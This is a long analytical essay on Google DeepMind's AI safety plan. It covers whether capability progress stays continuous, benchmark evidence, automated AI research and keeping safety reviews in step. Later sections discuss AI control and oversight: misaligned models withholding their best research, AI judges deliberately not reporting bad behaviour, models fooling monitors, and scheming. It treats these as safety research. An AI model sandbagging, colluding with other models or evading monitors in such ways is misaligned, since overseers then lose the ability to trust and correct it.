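Future AI could still differ from past technologies in a way that makes jumps more likely than the historical record suggests. Google DeepMind finds most of the proposed reasons weak, as Grace and Paul Christiano did before it. It takes most seriously the idea of a reasoning threshold, where many abilities might arrive together once a model can keep a line of thought coherent for long enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, does beat ordinary prompting only above a certain model size, but average performance with it improves smoothly. Other technologies also have thresholds, and large jumps in them are still rare.

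The first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024, offer a partial test of whether capabilities jump. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. On three measures, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off step up and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and training by trial and error works best.

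The step up was fairly small. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best model of June 2024 scores 130.0 and OpenAI's o1-mini, released that September, scores 136.6. Models without reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year, so this was roughly a year's progress in under three months. Developers had also begun to use more computing power for training by trial and error and for answering questions, so part of the step came from extra computing power. This does not look like the kind of jump that would make the plan fail.

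Such breaks are hard to detect as they happen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and looks for accelerations in the result. In tests on synthetic data, the method produced a high rate of false alarms.

### Which risks can wait

If capabilities grow smoothly, Google DeepMind can correct its safeguards from one generation of models to the next and doesn't have to protect against arbitrarily capable AI. It can plan for what might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, for instance by improving misuse detection before models become good at hacking, or strengthening sandboxes before models can copy themselves out. Releasing models in stages helps because users often discover abilities that the developer missed, although by then those abilities are already available to them.

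More speculative risks can wait until there is better evidence about the capabilities behind them, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else. The paper defers three that bear on self-improving AI:

- **Models that edit their own weights:** the weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. For the foreseeable future, Shah and colleagues expect AI to do the same kinds of research that people do, without rewriting itself directly.
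- **Superintelligence:** this would bring abilities that nobody can yet specify, so nobody can yet design safeguards for them.
- **Goal drift:** a model that learned enough while running could revise its basic concepts, and goals that depended on the old concepts might change with them. Safety training done beforehand might then no longer apply.

Google DeepMind set goal drift aside largely because models were poor at learning on the fly. It cited a 2020 forecast that AI would lag behind people at this for a long time, and a theoretical limit on how much step-by-step reasoning current designs can do. It also cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet that are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. It recommended that developers keep monitoring how well models learn on the fly, so they notice if goal drift becomes more plausible.

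### Learning on the fly since April 2025

The original puzzles are no longer hard for AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on them and 90.4% on a harder second set, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a results page from ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a closer test of what the deferral depends on. Chollet (2026) describes a collection of unfamiliar games with no instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline, so someone who finishes slowly gets well under 100%. These are official scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish in full:

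| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored even higher, 99.9%, with settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories. In one such test, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules. ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change". By December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% under similar settings.

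The way ARC Prize ran the test had hidden some of this progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness, the software connecting a model to the game, threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

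Outsiders got much further with models that were already available. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. The team reran the games that had gone badly and kept the better score, which raises the results a little. For Claude, the reruns used the stronger model. Chollet does not accept harnesses built for the benchmark in official results, though he told The Decoder that general-purpose settings open to all customers are fair.

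In the April 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues had warned that if outsiders found a technique that greatly improved released models, many users could suddenly gain abilities that no one had tested for safety. Most studies of emergence miss gains from better ways of using a model, because they vary its size and keep everything around it fixed. In this case the ability was playing puzzle games, so no harm came of it. But no new training run was involved, so a schedule that triggers tests by training compute would not have caught it.

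The gain seems to have been narrow, which the third condition allows for. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and 158.7 on Epoch AI's broad capability index. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but only 161.6 on the broad index. That 2.9-point difference is about eleven weeks' progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

The reason for deferring goal drift has nonetheless become much weaker. The paper treated ARC-AGI as a sign that the necessary ability was missing, but within 17 months a model was learning new games more efficiently than the typical person. By the paper's own standard, goal drift should now be reconsidered. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and learning them does not show that a model's own goals would change as it learned. In July, before GPT-6 Astra appeared, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported that AI still struggled to learn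 from experience at a complex board game.

### A new paradigm

The most direct challenge to approximate continuity is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how AI might work like a brain, thinks that large language models will never become superintelligent. He expects that a different kind of learning algorithm will, with very little warning.

His main evidence is the human brain. Humans share one brain design, built from a fairly small genome, and they invented farming, science and rockets without evolving specially for any of them. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack, and that developers currently compensate with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. He guesses that once somebody finds this core, a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.

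Byrnes also expects the last stage of development to be short, even if AI does not improve itself. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written, and then improves slowly. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so it would look unimpressive for most of its development. By the time it was clearly relevant to AGI, nearly all the hard work would be done. He estimates that zero to 30 person-years of research would then remain, over two years or less. The system might even make all the remaining progress in a single training run.

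A jump like that would be very large and very general, with almost no change in inputs. Google DeepMind's arguments from investment are weak evidence against it. Google DeepMind expects the current paradigm to last partly because companies have spent so much on hardware and so many people have trained in its methods, but a small group with a few graphics cards needs neither. The dilution argument has the same weakness, since it assumes that progress is the sum of many separate efforts.

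The historical record is the better reply, and Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Christiano's argument also applies, since somebody should build a worse version of the new system first, and it should already be useful. Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he can't see what it would be. His numbers are guesses, and he does not defend the one for computing power in the essay. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library. That prediction looks weaker now that GPT-5.6 Sol has, according to OpenAI, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

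Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a new paradigm could break continuity, and say they would then have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. But it isn't clear that Byrnes's scenario would count as a new paradigm. Shah and colleagues define the current one broadly, as learning and search powered by more computation, more data and better algorithms. Their examples of something outside it are systems that barely learn and uploaded human minds. A brain-like learning algorithm might count as one more training method within the current paradigm, and in that case the continuity assumption would have been wrong.

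If Byrnes is right, a laboratory that waited for evidence that the new paradigm works would have at most two years left to reconsider its approach, so he wants the safety work done while the paradigm still looks irrelevant. Google DeepMind's policy of deferring work on risks until there is evidence for them would postpone that work until it was probably too late.

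## How the paper makes continuity and acceleration compatible

Shah and colleagues reconcile their two assumptions in a short passage headed "Automated ML R&D". They see a significant chance that capabilities would make a large jump in a short span of calendar time once AI becomes as good as an expert at machine learning (ML) research, but they still expect approximate continuity to hold.

### The argument step by step

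The passage makes five moves:

1. AI that matches expert researchers could make capabilities rise very suddenly in calendar time.
2. It would do so by increasing the amount of research that gets done.
3. Research effort is an input to AI development, whether people or machines supply it.
4. Capabilities scale fairly smoothly with inputs.
5. A sudden rise by the calendar would therefore still be a smooth rise relative to inputs.

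Progress per month equals progress per doubling of inputs multiplied by the number of doublings per month. Approximate continuity restricts only the first factor, and accelerating improvement is about the second.

The argument so far is logically valid, but Shah and colleagues draw a slightly stronger conclusion, that the continuity assumption "will still hold" once AI automates research. This requires capabilities to keep scaling smoothly when machines supply most of the effort, which is an empirical claim that they assume.

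The growth model behind the acceleration assumption shows how the two can fit together, though Shah and colleagues do not work this out. With research fully automated on fixed chips, software efficiency *A* rises at a rate proportional to *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*), and research effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *A*. If *S* is the total effort so far, dividing one rate by the other makes d*A*/d*S* proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), and so eventually

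*A* ∝ *S*^(1/(1+*β*−*λ*))

With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, efficiency becomes infinite in finite time, yet each doubling of accumulated effort multiplies efficiency by only about 2.16. With the values swapped, progress keeps slowing, and the multiplier is 1.88. On a chart of efficiency against accumulated effort with logarithmic axes, both cases are straight lines with nearly the same slope, and the chart would not show that the first leaves people far less time to respond. The equation is smooth by construction, so it proves that the assumptions are consistent but gives no evidence that real research is smooth.

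### If research effort itself jumps

Shah and colleagues word the continuity assumption in two ways. Their summary rules out large jumps "given relatively gradual increases in the inputs". The fuller statement later in the paper is that capabilities scale smoothly with inputs, with no requirement that the inputs rise gradually. The difference matters if a laboratory suddenly has a hundred times as many researchers because a new model can do the job. The summary's version does not cover this case, so it would remain true however much capabilities jumped.

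The fuller wording is easier to reconcile with a sudden increase in AI researchers, as long as "effort" means the total amount of research done so far and not the number of researchers at work today. Suppose a field has built up 10,000 researcher-years of work and 1,000 people are adding to it, so the total would take ten years to double. If 100,000 AI researchers join them, each as productive as a person, it doubles in about 36 days. The workforce grows about a hundredfold overnight, but the total still grows continuously, so capabilities that depend on it would rise very quickly without a sudden jump. The paper does not specify which meaning of "effort" applies.

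Shah also gives a reason to think the workforce won't jump like this. In a December 2025 interview, he told Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably be very expensive, perhaps more so than human researchers. He pictures a system with fairly poor judgement that compensates with enormous amounts of reasoning, going down dead ends a person would avoid. Its cost would then fall, and progress would accelerate as it became cheaper than people. He therefore expects the process to take years, not months, from the point when AI barely matches human researchers.

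Shah's forecast about prices was his own view, not the company's. Google DeepMind has also planned for the alternative, since the higher machine-learning threshold in its May 2024 Framework describes full automation at low cost. If the first such system were cheap, research effort would surge as fast as the laboratory could find chips to run it.

### When acceleration counts as a jump

Progress can be continuous and still accelerate so sharply that extrapolation fails. Suppose four successive doublings of a laboratory's inputs bring gains of 10, 20, 40 and 80 points. This progress could be continuous throughout, but a safety team that had prepared for a gain of 10 points from the last doubling would face a gain of 80.

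Footnote 9 of the paper counts sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump, because the implications are similar. This applies only when capabilities accelerate relative to computing power, research effort and data, not relative to time. So the plan allows for hyperbolic growth over time, but it would fail if growth were hyperbolic relative to those inputs.

In the growth model, hyperbolic growth relative to accumulated effort would require *λ* to exceed *β* by more than 1. If *β* were 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would have to speed up progress almost threefold. Erdil and colleagues put *λ* at about 0.39 for computer chess, so such growth looks very unlikely. But the model assumes that *λ* and *β* stay constant, so it can't represent a discovery that changes how research turns into capability. People who expect jumps have that kind of discovery in mind.

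Footnote 9 also gives no figure for "sufficiently drastic". The threshold presumably lies somewhere between a doubling that brings 12 points instead of 10 and one that brings 80. A laboratory that wanted to use the footnote as a warning sign would have to choose the exact figure itself.

### Safety research in parallel

Even if capabilities improve smoothly relative to inputs, people would have no more calendar time to respond. The passage therefore ends by also measuring progress against the labour that goes into analysing new capabilities and preparing for them. If AI does much of this work, a jump in capabilities over calendar time would look "more on trend" relative to that labour.

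For example, suppose a laboratory has 50 safety researchers and its inputs double every six months. The team does 25 person-years of safety work per doubling. If inputs begin to double every month and the team stays the same size, it does only about four. Getting back to 25 would take the equivalent of 300 researchers, and AI would have to supply nearly all of the extra 250.

Shah and colleagues expect people to foresee the risks that the paper defers, such as goal drift and superintelligence, "as long as we accelerate safety and security research in parallel". So even if AI progress is continuous, that justifies deferring those risks only if safety and security research also accelerates.

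Whether AI progress is continuous depends on the technology, not on a company's choices. But a company can partly control whether safety research keeps up, because it decides how to divide its computing power. If safety always gets a tenth of all research effort, human and automated, the amount of safety work per doubling doesn't fall merely because doublings come faster. If the company automates capabilities research but leaves safety to its existing staff, safety work per doubling falls in proportion to the speed-up. Whether AI would be as useful for safety research as for capabilities research is a separate question.

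### A three-month safety review

A safety review takes time from start to finish, so the speed of reviews has to keep pace as well as the labour. The paper gives no worked example, but a simple one shows what the condition requires.

Suppose that inputs double every six months and a review takes three months, so that each review spans half a doubling. If automated research then cuts the doubling time to one month, the same review spans three doublings. But if AI also makes every part of the review six times faster, the review takes two weeks and again spans half a doubling, so the reviewers are no further behind than they were before the acceleration.

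Now suppose that a fifth of the review can't be sped up, perhaps because outside experts have to examine the results and agree on what they mean. That part still takes 0.6 months, while the same tools cut the rest from 2.4 months to 0.4. The review then takes one month and spans a full doubling, twice as much as before. Even with infinitely fast tools, it would span 0.6 of a doubling.

| Share of review that can't be sped up | Review length with sixfold faster tools | Doublings per review | Speed-up of the rest needed to restore half a doubling |
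|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months | 0.5 | 6× |
| 5% | 0.63 months | 0.63 | 8.1× |
| 10% | 0.75 months | 0.75 | 13.5× |
| 20% | 1 month | 1 | Impossible |
| 50% | 1.75 months | 1.75 | Impossible |

When progress becomes six times faster, a laboratory can restore the old ratio only if the part of the review that can't be shortened takes less than a sixth of the original time. If progress becomes sixty times faster, that part must take less than a sixtieth, or a day and a half of a three-month review.

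The safety buffer in the May 2024 Framework is a sixfold rise in effective compute, or about 2.6 doublings, so it can absorb some of the extra exposure. If inputs stand for effective compute and double every month, a three-month review would overrun the buffer, but a one-month review would leave more than one and a half doublings to spare. The plan would therefore still work if a fifth of the review could not be shortened. If inputs doubled every week, though, those 18 fixed days would use up almost all of the buffer.

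Faster progress also makes test results go out of date sooner. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah argued that a company doesn't always need to test a model just before releasing it. If a test a month ago put the model below the threshold by a reasonable buffer, he said, nothing huge will have changed since. This is sound when inputs double every six months. If they double every month, a month-old result is six times as stale, so a laboratory would do better to measure the age of its tests by how much inputs have grown than by how many days have passed.

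Shah made an exception for how a model is inclined to behave, as opposed to what it can do. Small changes in the last stages of training can change behaviour a lot, so a model could have much worse intentions than its predecessor without being much more capable. A company whose safety argument depends on its models behaving well has to check each new one, even if capabilities are rising smoothly. If automated research also produces more models each year, the company will have more checks to do and less time for each.

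### How to measure automated research effort

Counting automated research as an input makes continuity harder to disprove, a problem that Shah and colleagues do not discuss. Their growth model sets research effort equal to *cA*, computing power times software efficiency. If computing power is fixed, a chart of efficiency against current effort is a straight line by definition. Even if efficiency rose a hundredfold overnight, effort would also rise a hundredfold and the line would stay straight.

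Plotting efficiency against accumulated effort largely fixes this. A hundredfold overnight rise would appear as a vertical step, because the extra effort would have had no time to add up. But someone still has to decide how much each hour of an AI's work is worth:

- **Count chip-hours.** On a fixed stock of chips these build up at a constant rate, so the chart is the same as one drawn against the calendar. Any strong acceleration from better software then looks like a jump, even the kind that Shah and colleagues say is compatible with continuity.
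- **Adjust for quality.** An hour of work by a better AI now counts for more. But if capabilities leap unexpectedly, the laboratory can always decide afterwards that its AI must have been doing more research than anyone realised.

Partial automation is even harder to measure. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah distinguished AI as a tool, like a microscope, from AI that adds to the number of researchers, which would have to come up with ideas across the whole field. He thinks better tools are a normal part of research and usually leave progress on its existing trend. Suppose a coding agent lets a laboratory run three times as many experiments with the same staff. The laboratory's research effort has tripled if the agent counts as labour, but hasn't changed if it counts as a tool. The estimated capability gain per unit of effort therefore differs threefold depending on which count is used.

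A laboratory can avoid most of this by making forecasts. Shah's spoken version of the assumption is easier to test than the written one. It says that a laboratory can have a decent sense of how much progress it will make if it knows how much computing power and labour it expects to use over some period. The laboratory could fix a rule for converting AI work into researcher-months, write down the gain it expects and compare this with the result. If the forecasts were repeatedly far too low, continuity would have failed in the way that matters for safety planning, however the laboratory explained the errors afterwards.

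Such a test would also need a stated margin of error. A critic called GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 relatively discontinuous jumps. A reply on the paper's behalf, reproduced in *On Google's Safety Plan*, put them "firmly within our definition of continuity" and said that the approach should handle larger ones. The paper's summary gives an example of a jump that would be too large, a single step from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. The range between these examples is enormous. The three conditions for a tolerable surprise (not too large, too frequent or too general) narrow the range but don't set a numerical limit.

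According to the same reply, a new release can look like a big jump to users when the developer saw continuous progress. That is probably true of many releases. It also means that outsiders can't check the assumption from public models alone, since they don't see the versions in between or how much research went into them.

### Evidence measured on other axes

Even a good measure of research effort would not help much without data on how capabilities respond to it, and Google DeepMind's evidence for continuity is mostly about other quantities. The scaling studies plot capability against the computing power used for training, so they are more useful for predicting the effects of a bigger training run than those of better research. The evidence is strongest for computing power, but in a feedback loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, computing power stays the same and all the progress comes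 from better methods.

The historical evidence has a different mismatch, because AI Impacts measured past jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate rather than in effort. Years are a fair substitute for effort when effort grows steadily, but not when automation makes it grow much faster. If the number of researchers rises by 5% a year, a century corresponds to about seven doublings. In the review example, one year at the faster pace contains twelve doublings, which would have taken six years before. Capabilities could respond smoothly to inputs and still end the year five years ahead of the old trend.

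The paper comes closest to a direct test with the Stockfish estimate in its case for acceleration, because the number of test runs is a measure of research effort. The neural network added in 2020 caused one jump in about a decade, in a program that only plays chess, which would meet the conditions that surprises be rare and narrow. But it also shows that a single idea can cause a jump even when research effort is steady and well recorded.

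Shah and colleagues' argument that any single breakthrough matters less in a large research field fits the claim better, because it is about research effort. They note that the argument requires separate lines of work to be at least partly independent. Thousands of human researchers with different training and hunches meet that condition reasonably well, but a hundred thousand copies of one model might not. The copies could all overlook the same idea, then all exploit it once one of them found it.

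The effect could be large. If a hundred lines of work are independent and the gain from each typically varies by ten points from year to year, the average gain varies by only one point. If each pair instead has a correlation of 0.25, the average varies by about five points, and adding more copies barely reduces this. A laboratory could counter this by using several different models or giving its copies different starting points. Still, a finding about human research communities may not apply to automated ones, and in April 2025 nobody had enough experience of automated research to check.

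So the claim that progress will stay continuous after AI research is automated assumes that capabilities will increase with machine effort roughly as they have with human effort. This is a reasonable assumption, because large jumps have been rare in many technologies and automated researchers will at first do much the same work as human ones. But it is less certain than the logical point that progress can be both fast and smooth.

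### Steps that run on calendar time

Some safety measures, such as learning from deployment, are slow because of how people and institutions work, and faster research would not shorten them much. Shah and colleagues rely on users to discover capabilities that a company has missed. Suppose this takes two months for a typical model. Inputs that double every six months would go through a third of a doubling in that time, while inputs that double every month would go through two, and the company might already have replaced the model. AI testers could find some of these capabilities sooner, but they could not show how criminals, schools or hospitals would actually use a system.

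Outside review depends on expertise that takes time to build. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shah said he would rather have independent auditors examine AI companies in detail than have the companies make firm promises. Wiblin described how central banks keep specialists in constant contact with the banks they oversee, and Shah called that almost exactly the model he would want. Such specialists need to already know a company's systems well, and their knowledge would go out of date much faster if the systems changed every few weeks.

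Lawmaking is slower still. If inputs double every six months, they grow 16-fold in the two years a statute might take to pass and come into effect. If they doubled every month, they would grow nearly 17 million-fold. No known supply of chips would let a laboratory sustain that rate for two years, but after even a few months of it, legislators would be regulating systems that no longer existed.

Shah shares this concern. He told Wiblin that AI that can speed up capabilities research might help much less with governance, which needs different skills, and that people in government may not want to use AI in this way. He had no solution, but said that speeding up governance was one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers. The paper's condition covers only safety and security research, so a company could meet it in full without doing anything to speed up governance.

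Capabilities research also has slow steps, such as experiments that have to run one after another. If those delays kept the doubling time from falling below two months, the one-month review in the example would again span only half a doubling. The outcome depends on which side has the longer unavoidable delays, and Shah and colleagues do not compare them.

A company can also lengthen the doubling time on purpose. Shah listed slowing down, pausing development and going to governments as options if Google DeepMind found itself unprepared. But the paper warns that restraint by one developer may not accomplish much if a less cautious one races ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including Google DeepMind, have tried to address this problem in a joint statement. They ask the US government to support an international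 effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

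## Using AI to keep safety research in step

Shah and colleagues expect safety research to get some of the AI help it needs without special effort. They think that in the near term AI will speed up tasks that capabilities and safety research share: implementing experiments, building datasets, and reward modelling (getting one model to score another's answers). AI should therefore accelerate both kinds of research "at roughly similar rates".

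The forum post *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* similarly observes that many alignment tasks are typical of machine-learning engineering, such as debugging large code bases and finding good training data. But the rates will be similar only if the shared tasks also take up a similar proportion of the work. Suppose they take up 80% of the time in capabilities research and 50% in safety research, with the rest spent on tasks like deciding what to test and interpreting the results.

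| Speed-up of shared tasks | Capabilities research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 10× | 3.6× | 1.8× |
| Unlimited | 5× | 2× |

These percentages are invented, and the real ones might favour safety. But if they differ at all, the gap between the speed-ups widens as the tools improve, so similar speed-ups now would be weak evidence that they will stay similar.

Shah and colleagues make no prediction for the longer term. They say that if AI turns out to help capabilities research much more than safety research, developers may need to invest more in applying AI to safety. They leave how to do this for future work, because it depends on what future AI is good at. This deferral is more awkward than their others, because they put off goal drift and superintelligence on the condition that safety research accelerates too. Here they put off working out how to meet that condition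 if it isn't met by default.

OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, led by Jan Leike, focused on automating alignment research. Google DeepMind agrees that developers should automate this research when feasible, but sees automation as a way to speed it up, not as "the primary aim". This fits its preference for safeguards that work at any time. Better oversight and monitoring are useful even if no model ever becomes a good alignment researcher, whereas a plan centred on automation is mainly useful once such a model exists. But the two approaches become more similar as AI progress accelerates, because Shah and colleagues say their own strategy must eventually rely heavily on AI assistance.

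### Bootstrapping

Shah and colleagues expect that automated researchers may make human researchers obsolete before anyone develops superintelligence, if anyone ever does. Safety would then depend on bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned AI aligns the next one better than people could.

Google DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developer intended. The second is to treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and monitoring its actions so that it can't cause severe harm even if this training has failed.

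Only the first line of defense, alignment, makes bootstrapping possible, because an aligned model will try its best to align its successor. A misaligned model under good security might cause no severe harm and still do poor research. It could withhold its best idea and propose a mediocre one, and a monitor that looks for stolen weights or attacks on servers would find nothing wrong. Sabotage is also harder to catch in research than in routine work, because nobody has a correct answer to compare new work with.

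The second line of defense protects a company less as it hands more of its safety research to AI. The company could, in principle, get useful software from a misaligned model that it monitors closely, but it could not rely on that model to align the next one.

### Oversight through debate

To train an aligned model, developers have to tell good outputs from bad ones, including outputs that no person could judge alone. Amplified oversight uses AI to help them judge. It aims for feedback as good as a person would give after understanding all the AI's reasons for an output and reflecting on them for as long as necessary.

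Google DeepMind planned to focus on debate, in which two copies of a model try to expose flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a contract thousands of pages long. Even expert lawyers would take a very long time to check it, but if a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

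In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions that are far too large to check directly. Suppose a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels. There are a million claims at the bottom, but the debaters argue down a single path, so the judge considers only six steps. An honest debater wins by choosing the path that leads to the flaw in the argument, provided it knows where the flaw is. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

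Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into, say, a thousand parts, only one of which is false, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the false part to challenge. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a partial remedy called prover-estimator debate, in which the honest debater gives a probability for each part instead of picking one. It could call every part 99.9% likely and still put the whole claim at only 37%, if the parts are independent. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents it from knowing.

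Up to 2024, the experimental evidence for debate was much weaker than the theory. Most experiments used a reading test in which the judge could not see the full passage and had to rely on the debaters. In two early studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. When Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained models to debate, judges' accuracy rose by about 4%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly beat asking the weaker judge directly. This result is the most worrying for bootstrapping, because a future AI would reason better than its overseers as well as having read more.

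Google DeepMind has continued to run debate experiments, which Shah and Farquhar say take up most of the amplified oversight team's effort. The team had not published them as of July 2026.

### The dispute over AI judges

Human judges can't review every action of a widely used model, so cheaper AI judges would do most of the reviewing. Such a judge might be misaligned and deliberately not report bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, to judge the next. They would also test judges by planting bad behaviour for them to find. To help a misaligned model, a judge would have to ignore bad behaviour reliably, because reporting even half of it would probably be enough to train the behaviour away. Tests are good at revealing a judge that does this, unless it can tell planted examples from real ones.

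When the authors summarised the paper on a forum for alignment researchers, one reader objected that amplified oversight assumes what it is supposed to produce, because somebody must already have given the debaters and the judge the goal of finding the truth. One of the paper's authors replied that the debaters need no such goal, because the rules aim to make honesty the winning strategy. The author conceded that the theorems often show that honesty is a winning strategy but not that it is the only one, and that training may not find the strategy the theory predicts. The judge does need to care about the truth, but the author did not think this was a terrible assumption.

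The reader accepted this for human judges but called it a "wild assumption" for AI ones. The reader said that no fully aligned model exists or will exist soon, so each generation would be at most as well aligned as the one that judged it, and probably less. The author thought each generation could turn out better or worse aligned than its judge. A more capable model is better at finding the situations in which a model would misbehave, so developers can train its successor on a wider range of them.

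A simple model shows where the reader and the author disagree. Suppose each generation inherits its predecessor's faults, except for a fraction *f* that the predecessor finds and removes, and training adds *n* new ones. The number of faults eventually settles at *n*/*f*. With ten new faults per generation, that is 20 if the predecessor finds half of them and 100 if it finds a tenth. If it finds none, faults keep accumulating, which is roughly what the reader expected. The author gave a reason to expect *f* to be above zero and to rise with capability, but neither of them offered evidence of its size.

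The reader also worried that a capable model would fool the first judge, which uses little compute to screen the model's actions. The author agreed that this could happen, but replied that any alignment method could fail and the AI could then evade every other defence, and that the plan does not try to survive that. They also disagreed about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour. The reader thought that it only hides problems, as easy jailbreaks show, while the author thought that it works on current models. If the reader is right, bootstrapping has no sound model to start from.

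### Research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) adopts a milestone from Leike, which is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build this AI, and would then have faster and more plentiful help with the remaining work. They could keep control at that point and go on checking the AI's work.

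Whether researchers could check an AI's safety research depends on the kind of research. In some work, success means improving a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In normal science, researchers run experiments and test predictions, and experts usually come to agree. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, researchers can only think and argue, and disagreements persist for generations.

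Carlsmith is optimistic about alignment research that resembles normal science, because its experiments run at the speed of computers and researchers can look inside the systems they study more easily than most biologists can. The experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities research, so if a chip shortage limits automated researchers, they could help safety research more than capabilities research. Companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem of checking AI's work, because flattery and cheating by AI hinder nearly everything they want to automate.

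But capabilities research has more metrics to improve, and its failures are easier to recover from. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous model is safe. A commenter on the forum version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that revenue and chip production will always provide an objective test of capabilities, while only fallible human judgement can assess alignment. On this view, capabilities research may be easier to automate, and no amount of effort would remove that risk.

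Alignment also needs conceptual research, including threat models, overall strategies and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Carlsmith lists Shah and colleagues' paper as an example of this research. An automated researcher that revised the assumption of approximate continuity would be doing conceptual research, the kind of work people are worst at checking.

Carlsmith hopes to use automated experiments to improve the checking. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model and a method such as debate to reach the same results. They could also plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them. A scheming AI, meaning one secretly working towards its own ends, could undermine this by deliberately withholding good research.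 Companies might also spend too little time, money or computing power on the work. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at success but that failure is plausible in each of these ways.

### Google DeepMind's use of AI in safety research

Shah and Farquhar describe several ways AI already helps Google DeepMind's safety researchers, but don't estimate how much time it saves. Several of the team's alignment projects have used a set of agents that compares two versions of a model and quickly reports how a safety technique has changed the model's behaviour. Another system, Gram, tests models for a tendency to sabotage their work, then looks for the cause of any misbehaviour it finds.

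These tools support the claim about shared tasks, since comparing models is useful in any kind of AI research. They also show its limits, because AI may speed up the easier safety research without advancing the harder work. Shah and Farquhar say that automated auditing is very tractable but may not matter for existential safety, while tests that could catch a model skilfully hiding its intentions would matter enormously but seem intractable.

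The team also studied how AI can help people check facts in a model's output. Human raters did much better when they saw evidence an AI had gathered. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and its confidence, they could trust the AI too much, and their accuracy fell. This matters for debate, where the debaters' whole task is to persuade the judge.

The team has also changed its priorities in a way that fits bootstrapping. It used to avoid work on aligning current Gemini models, preferring ideas it thought could scale to superintelligence. It now does much more work on aligning current models, partly because near-future Gemini models might drive AI research, which would make their alignment very important.

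### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, published in April 2026, gives more detailed measurements from an experiment on a small version of the oversight problem. A weak model teaches a stronger one, standing in for people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full potential that the training recovers. If the teacher scored 60% on a test and the student could reach 80%, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 70%.

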